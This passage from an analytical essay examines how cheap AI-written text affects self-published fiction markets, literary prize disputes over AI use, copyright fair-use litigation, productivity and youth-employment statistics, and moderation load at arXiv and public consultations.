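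Even so, the comparison is observational, and other things changed between 2023 and 2025, including the number of human-written books. Books with no AI text make up 62.9% of a catalogue that grew 38.3-fold, so there are about 24 of them for every book released in the first quarter. A constant release rate would have given 13. Authors who didn't use AI were also publishing much faster and competing with one another. Some successful authors may have begun using AI, which would lower the average for the group they left without reducing anyone's income. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, both for books with AI text and for those without, while the number of AI books was increasing.

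Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that their comparisons don't prove causation, but they point to fantasy and horror, which they treat as one genre. AI text arrived there later than in any other genre and remained least common, and the launch revenue of books without it rose by 35%. That is consistent with dilution and hard to explain by a market-wide slump. But this is only one of eight genres, and fantasy was in fashion in those years. The researchers also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places where AI books were scarcest and about 63% where they were most common. This is partly arithmetic, because every AI book in the top 25 takes a place from another book.

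A more convincing test would follow the same authors' earnings before and after AI books arrived in their genres. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, ran a similar test on uploads to Pixiv, a site for illustrators. Illustrators who drew subjects more heavily affected by AI, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. Novelists seem to have reacted differently. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were publishing before language models have kept up their output of books without AI text. This doesn't contradict Chakrabarty and colleagues, because an author can publish as much as ever and earn less from it. Dilution plausibly explains at least part of the fall in launch revenue, but nobody knows how much.

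### What readers gain

Machine-written novels can benefit readers even when they hurt authors. Suppose human authors publish 100,000 books in a month, and one in a thousand is loved by many readers. AI users then add 200,000 more, of which one in four thousand is that good. The share of loved books halves, but their number rises from 100 to 150. Seth and Andrey call the extra attempts "shots on goal" in *The Economics of Book Slop*.

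Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the benefit as consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay. They inferred this value from what people choose to buy. In one version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus by 7% in 2025, while in the other they say only that the gain was modest. Their method assumes that buyers' choices reflect what they want, but none of the books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed whether it contained AI text, so some buyers may have paid for books they would have refused if they had known.

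There is less evidence that readers benefit from lower prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention the possibility, but revenue in their sample grew faster than copies sold, which implies that the average price rose about 22%. Books with substantial AI text did cost about 8% less per copy than books with none. Both figures are rough because the data don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service.

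Readers also have to find the good books. The bestsellers should change more slowly if readers are falling back on familiar titles, but the figures show no clear trend. The share of top-25 books with no AI text that kept their places from one quarter to the next fell to about 28% and then recovered to about 62%. These figures track books rather than authors, so they can't show whether reputation matters more than it did. If it does, the reputation may belong to a pen name whose owner uses AI to give readers new books quickly, much as a famous novelist can by employing ghostwriters.

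### *Shy Girl* and the Goncourt

Traditional publishers and prize juries have so far treated AI writing mainly as a question of honesty. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated, as Chakrabarty and colleagues recount. Such a finding is a statistical judgement about the text and can't show who used the AI or how.

The French dispute over *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), Thelyson Orelien's first novel, raises the same problem. The novel had won a prize from the bookselling chain Fnac, and on 2 September the Goncourt academy put it on a longlist of sixteen. An anonymous account on X then accused Orelien of having written almost all of it with AI, and an analysis with Pangram supported the accusation. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Pangram's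 developer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but conceded that a statistical analysis leaves some uncertainty. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* reports that Orelien denied using AI, called the campaign against him racially motivated and promised a file proving that he had written the book himself.

The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, at first urged caution, but on 25 September the academy removed the novel, saying it was in all likelihood "very largely the product of an artificial intelligence". The book had sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, and sales peaked after the accusations, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026). Some people may have bought it out of curiosity about the scandal, so the figures don't show that readers are indifferent to how a novel was made.

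In October Orelien again denied that AI had written the novel, but he admitted that he had plagiarized earlier in his career (24matins, *Thélyson Orélien nie l'IA dans son roman, mais admet des plagiats*, 2026). A week later his Canadian publisher, Boréal, announced that AI had played a part in the writing and broke with him. Boréal relied on traces in his working files' metadata, the hidden record of how a document was made. Legouge's *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (2026) points out that these traces don't reveal what the AI did, which could range from correcting commas to writing whole chapters.

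Claudel defended the exclusion in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), saying that everything pointed the same way whichever detector was used. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because detectors trained on similar texts can make the same mistake. The metadata are more useful because they are a different kind of evidence. Together, the detector results and the metadata make it likely that Orelien used AI somehow. It is still an allegation that a machine wrote most of his novel, and he denies it.

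Philippe Jaenada won the Goncourt on 3 November. The next day, Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026) reported that he had used AI in the winning book to "play with reader". The two cases may be very different, since an author can quote a chatbot as part of a literary game. But if some AI use is acceptable but a lot is not, juries need a rule about how much is allowed and a way to measure it without relying on a detector. They could ask finalists for dated drafts, for example, though a machine can easily produce those too.

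### Suspicion in the reviews

Ordinary readers make similar accusations with less evidence. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. All the books were non-fiction, so the results may not apply to novels.

Only 4.4% of the critical reviews raised a clear suspicion that the book was AI-generated. The figure was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories. Gardening came second, where reviewers complained that authors didn't seem to exist and that pictures looked machine-made. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" mainly as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. The evidence is much better when several readers independently found concrete signs in the same book,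 such as pasted chatbot answers.

Star ratings can hide the problem. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Readers can also suspect authors of using AI when they didn't. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants did barely better than chance at recognising AI-written self-descriptions. Practice seems to help, because people who use chatbots daily for writing do much better.

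Other experiments that Dibia cites found that people trust a text less when they learn that AI helped write it, even if the text is no worse. An author who admits to using AI can therefore expect to lose sales to one who keeps quiet, so voluntary labels are unlikely to work. Human authors also have no easy way to prove that they didn't use AI.

### Why dilution matters in court

Whether AI companies owe authors money could depend partly on market dilution. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier used the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original. Usually that harm comes from people reading the copy instead of the original. An AI company may copy thousands of romances to train a model that then writes new ones, none of which repeats a sentence from the originals. The dilution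 argument is that the company's copying still harmed the authors, because it made so many competing books possible.

Judge Vince Chhabria took this dilution argument seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case thirteen authors brought over the training of Meta's Llama models, but he ruled for Meta in June 2025. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found Meta's use "highly transformative", so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it. In the same week, Judge William Alsup found that training was fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, though he did not excuse the company's library of pirated books. Alsup rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

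Chhabria wanted to know whether AI and human books compete in the same markets, how this competition affects sales, and whether the effect will grow. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their study as an answer. The study is convincing evidence of competition in self-published genre fiction, where both kinds of book appear unlabeled in the same bestseller rankings. Its evidence of lost sales is the fall in launch revenue, but the cause of that fall is in doubt.

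The study also doesn't apply well to the Kadrey authors, who include Ta-Nehisi Coates, Junot Díaz and Laura Lippman and have well-known names and traditional publishers. Chhabria thought AI books would probably do little harm to sales of Agatha Christie but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Unknown authors may therefore have the best evidence of dilution, but they are the least able to pay for a lawsuit.

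Authors would also have to show that copying their books caused their losses. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write romances that sell as well, machine-written novels would have flooded the market anyway, and competition without copying doesn't infringe copyright.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure this connection by counting rare phrases, which they defined as strings of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. One example is "cross my eyes and puff out my cheeks like a demented chipmunk". Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the fifty top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.7% in the fifty top-earning books with none, and 19.1% in a separate group of prize-winning and nominated fiction. The AI books do contain a larger share of phrases already in print,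 but the share is nearly as high in human bestsellers, and the measure can't show that a model copied any particular book.

In June 2026 the Kadrey authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). His ruling and Alsup's depended on the evidence in each case, so neither settles the matter for other authors. The next important decision may come from New York, where OpenAI faces many combined copyright suits and has asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief in October urging him not to follow the two California rulings. The group argues that companies already buy licences for training data, and that courts should also count lost licensing income as harm. Authors could win on that argument even if nobody proves that machine-written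 novels reduced their sales.

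## What cheap long-form writing would do to work and public life

Most people would hardly notice if machines wrote half of all novels. For the wider economy, machine-written novels matter mainly as evidence of whether programs can write other long documents. Far more people make a living writing reports, legal briefs, software or research papers than writing fiction, and a program that can keep a 100,000-word story consistent looks as if it might do their work too. But success with novels is not always a good guide to success with other documents.

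### What a consistent novel shows

Writing a long report takes some of the same abilities as writing a novel. A company's debt can't be $40 million on page 12 and $60 million on page 90. A legal brief has to use each defined term in the same way throughout, and one part of a program has to call another by its correct name. A system that gets a character's name wrong after four chapters will probably get the name of a party to a contract wrong too. Failing to keep a novel consistent is therefore good evidence that a system can't do these jobs unaided, though succeeding is much weaker evidence that it can.

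The main reason is that novelists make up their facts, so a character's birth date only has to stay the same throughout the book. A birth date in a report also has to be true, and a report can be perfectly consistent and still be worthless. In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. A judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

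In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, Askitas (2025) distinguishes learning the structure of language, which models do consistently, from learning the truth, which is harder. He warns that people mistake fluency for insight, a serious risk for anyone who has to approve a long report in an afternoon. He goes too far in arguing that language models can't anticipate an idea nobody has expressed, because AI systems have since helped mathematicians find proofs that were in no training text.

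With software, the novel is misleading in the other direction, because it can make models look less capable than they are. A single contradiction can stop a program from running, but running it exposes the problem, and a model can keep trying until the tests pass. Models could therefore do difficult programming while they were still mixing up characters' birthdays. Research can be checked automatically only in part. A computer can check a proof, but not whether the question was worth asking, and METR's staff found none of the models' ideas for new tests useful.

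Much of the information that goes into office documents was not written down beforehand. A consultant's report may depend on what a client admitted over lunch, and a model can't use that information unless somebody supplies it.

### The formula, for books and for offices

Economists have a standard rule for estimating what a cheaper task is worth to the whole economy:

Gain in productivity ≈ the affected tasks' share of the economy × the average cost saving

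If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 1% less. This rule comes from a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, and it works best for small changes. When a cost falls sharply, people may buy much more of the cheaper thing, which changes its share of the economy. The rule also leaves out new products, such as a book nobody would have written at the old cost.

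American publishers took in about $32.5 billion in 2024, according to the Association of American Publishers. That was about 0.11% of the country's GDP of about $29 trillion. If writing accounted for a fifth of the cost of a book and AI did all of it for free, the gain would be 0.11% × 20%, or 0.022% of GDP, which is about $6.5 billion a year, or $19 for each American. This estimate is generous because it assumes AI writes every textbook and memoir as well as every novel. Even if books cost nothing to write, print and sell, the gain would be only about 0.11%. The loss of earnings could still be a disaster for some authors, even if it weren't visible in GDP.

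Office work is a much bigger target. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the same rule to the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much work AI could affect, how much of it firms could profitably hand over within ten years, and how much labour they would save on that portion. He then multiplied by labour's share of costs, because AI saves wages and not rent or electricity. The right-hand column of the table roughly doubles his first two inputs to show how much they affect the result.

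| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 | More generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% | 40% |
| Share of that work worth handing over within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on it | 27% | 27% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 2.9% |

Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.66% is thirty times the figure for books and would be worth about $200 billion a year, but it would take a decade to achieve. He lowered the estimate to 0.53% because the early experiments had tested easy tasks.

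The 19.9% figure now looks the most out of date, because it comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, before agents could finish software tasks lasting hours or a respectable share of freelance projects. The 23% figure was always a stopgap, because it came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for their own systems. A chatbot subscription costs much less, so more of the work should now be worth handing over.

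Later evidence does not clearly support a higher figure than Acemoglu's 27%, which averages the results of one experiment on writing tasks and another on customer service. The study in *Science* found a 3.6% gain for programmers, and DX found 10 to 15% more completed changes. Both figures are lower than 27%, but they are only roughly comparable with it because they measure gains across a programmer's whole job, while Acemoglu's figure applies only to the tasks that AI takes on.

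Even the generous case comes to less than 0.3% a year. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy within a decade has to believe either that it will save nearly all the labour on a large share of work or that it will speed up research. Faster research would create new products and methods, which the formula leaves out. This disagreement is more useful than arguing about whether chatbots are overhyped, because each side can say which number it thinks is wrong.

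### From capability to measured output

The formula assumes that firms make the savings. Before that happens, a capable model has to become reliable, people have to use it for a good part of their work, and firms have to reorganise around it. Statisticians should expect to find more output only after these changes.

Reliability matters because somebody has to check the work. A report might take 15 hours to research and 25 to draft. If AI cuts the drafting to one hour but checking the draft takes ten, the total falls from 40 hours to 26, a saving of 35%. If checking takes 24 hours, the firm saves nothing. To show that AI saves time even with checking included, a company could publish the hours its staff spend on each accepted report, including time lost on discarded drafts.

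The best measure of adoption is the share of working hours that involve AI. Surveys find that nearly 50% of American workers use AI, but that includes people who use it to tidy up one email a week. Spending is a better indicator. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks mainstream companies are pulling back on tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. Firms with venture capital are buying more and more of them. However, spending can fall even when use doesn't, because prices also fall and a firm may switch to a cheaper model.

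Reorganised work is harder to see from outside. A law firm gains little from drafting briefs in an hour if each one still waits nine days for a partner to read it. Signs of reorganisation would be fewer handovers, different job descriptions and shorter waits. Slok's *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026) cites a New York Fed survey from August of firms that use AI, in which 34% of service firms and 22% of manufacturers were retraining staff, while only 4% and 0% reported layoffs. That suggests some firms have started to reorganise, though "retraining" could mean anything from an afternoon's course to a year's.

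Higher productivity would show up in the statistics as more goods and services for each hour worked. Statisticians can miss improvements in quality, so a better report at the same price may not count as more output. Comparisons between industries can also mislead. TD Economics finds that Canadian industries that use more AI are also more productive, but calls the evidence limited. Banks and software companies may already have been more productive and quicker to try AI before chatbots existed.

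### Young workers

The clearest change in the data so far is among young people in America. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

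They found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for all occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

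Firms were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but young people already in those jobs were no more likely to leave than before. Employment also fell most where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or grew where they mainly use it as an aid. High interest rates and remote work do not easily explain that difference, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

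Education is a bigger difficulty, because exposed jobs employ more graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9.1 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. In a larger set of firms, the same adjustment cut the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9. The adjustment may remove a real effect of AI, if models are best at what students learn at university. The researchers don't claim to know whether it does, and they describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

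Timing raises another doubt. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found that hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain weakened starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so it can't have started a decline that began earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that trends in exposed and less exposed jobs differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although the resulting gap had closed by November 2022.

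The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Hiring could fall without reducing headcount if fewer people were leaving their jobs or if firms were using more temporary contracts. Only the first explanation would resemble what happened in America.

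Canadian evidence gives less reason to think AI is behind weaker hiring. Statistics Canada's November study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to it. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported that young people may be finding it harder to get a job, but not necessarily because of AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, found that since 2019 unemployed people had found it relatively harder to get highly exposed jobs, although workers left or lost jobs at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations.

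A general slowdown hurts newcomers in every occupation, and AI could make it worse in some, so falling youth hiring in jobs that AI barely touches doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere. But critics and enthusiasts who cite unemployed graduates as proof of AI's power are counting many people whom AI did not affect. AI probably caused part of the American gap, but nobody can yet say how much. A firm that hires fewer beginners also hasn't necessarily produced more.

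### Firms' returns

If AI were saving companies a lot of labour, their accounts should begin to show it. In October 2026 Slok wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". He compared seven technology giants, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing benefits* that revenue per worker at the seven rose from $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026. At the others it has stayed at about $550,000 since 2019. Profit margins followed much the same pattern.

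These figures can't show that the gain is "zero." If Acemoglu's estimate were exactly right, AI would add about $360 a year to revenue of $550,000 per worker, which is too little to see on a chart. A flat line rules out a large gain across the 493 companies, but not a small one. Profit margins could also stay flat while productivity rose if competition forced firms to pass the savings on to customers.

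The seven giants are also poor evidence that AI pays. Several of them sell AI, or the chips and computing power it needs, so they earn more when other companies buy it, whether or not the buyers benefit. The San Francisco Fed's estimate of productivity growth, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, supports Slok better. It has shown no lift from AI either, and it doesn't depend on who keeps the gains.

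Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits. But much of AI's contribution to American growth so far has come from building data centres and from people spending more as their shares rose. Goldman estimates that this extra spending added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year. The construction and the spending would both have happened even if chatbots were useless, as long as investors believed otherwise, so they are little evidence of how well AI works.

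Lichtenberg also reports Goldman's finding that, outside manufacturing, American industries where more firms use AI have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. Hatzius takes this as a sign that AI's effects are spreading beyond technology. The correlation could arise because firms are replacing people with AI, or because struggling firms are trying AI to cut costs. Slok believes AI is holding down wages in exposed occupations, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted and base pay had not.

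### Oversold or early

One reading of this evidence is that companies sold chatbots as labour-saving and customers have found that they aren't. The other is that the savings are real but slow. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Slok had recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark from the 1980s that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth later picked up, in the mid-1990s. Slok raised the possibility of a "J-curve", though he added, "Maybe not." In a J-curve, a new technology at first does nothing for productivity, or even lowers it, because firms spend time and money on training and new procedures before they see a return.

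In July, Fortune (2026) listed Slok's reasons to expect a delay, all of them ordinary: regulation, data protection and the effort of fitting AI into existing work. A hospital, for example, can't start sending patients' records to a chatbot just because a new model has been released. But computers are a favourable comparison, because we remember them for productivity gains that eventually came. Many products that didn't raise productivity in their first four years didn't raise it in the next twenty either.

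Flat productivity in 2026 could mean that the gains are still to come or that chatbots were oversold, so another flat year won't settle much. Comparing firms by how long they have used AI should be more informative. If the gains arrive late, firms that began using it seriously in 2024 should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that began in 2026, and their lead should grow. If chatbots were oversold, the early users should perform much like the others, and many should stop paying once their trials end, even as the models improve.

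This comparison can mislead, because well-run firms may adopt AI sooner and would have grown faster anyway. A better test is for a large company to introduce the same tools in its branches in a random order and publish each branch's output. People who expect the gains to come later should also commit to a date and a size, because otherwise their claim, like the hype cycle, is too hard to refute. For example, they might predict that by the end of 2029, branches that have used the tools for three years will produce at least 5% more per hour than they would have without them.

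### More papers than moderators can handle

Making documents easier to write also affects institutions that accept them from anyone. The best figures come from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. At the earlier rate of growth, there would have been about 25,000 in September 2026.

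The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, so the volunteer moderators had to restrain only a few people. That limit is now gone. September's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Spending even ten minutes on each of the 20,000 extra submissions would take about 3,300 hours a month, or the full-time work of about twenty people.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the rule a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026), and nobody may have more than three under consideration at once. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large team can get around it by taking turns.

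Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported. But October is usually busier than September, and the increase between the two months was only 4.4%, compared with about 18% in 2024. The limit may have held back some papers while the number of people submitting kept growing, though one month of data is too little to tell.

More papers could also mean more science. Avasthi argues that researchers using AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the limit ties the pace of science to how much volunteers can read. She has a point, because a limit on numbers treats someone with three good results in a month the same as someone with three bad ones. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and in a field moving this fast some of that growth must be real work. But moderators have also reported more thin, narrow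 papers. Submission counts can't show the balance between the two. Experts could get some idea of it by judging a sample of papers from 2024 and 2026 without knowing the dates.

Other archives have gone further. SocArXiv, a social science archive, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy. Honest authors with good papers on AI had to wait or go elsewhere, partly because of papers that other people had written with little effort.

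### Courts and public consultations

No comparable count seems to exist for courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with citations or other material invented by AI, and it listed more than 500 by the end of 2025. The database includes only errors that somebody caught, and people have become better at looking for them, so it can't show how many filings AI has helped to write or whether courts are slower as a result. It does show that many others have repeated the mistake made by the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, despite the publicity about that case.

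Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk before chatbots could write them. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had sent about 7.7 million of them. Repeated wording helped analysts spot many of the fakes.

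Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early one to write 1,001 comments for a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments received. People he tested did no better than chance at telling them from human ones, and he withdrew them after the experiment. American agencies have to answer the significant arguments in a consultation rather than count votes, so a million copies of one letter add little to their work. A thousand letters that each make a different, plausible argument now cost almost nothing to write and could take months to answer.
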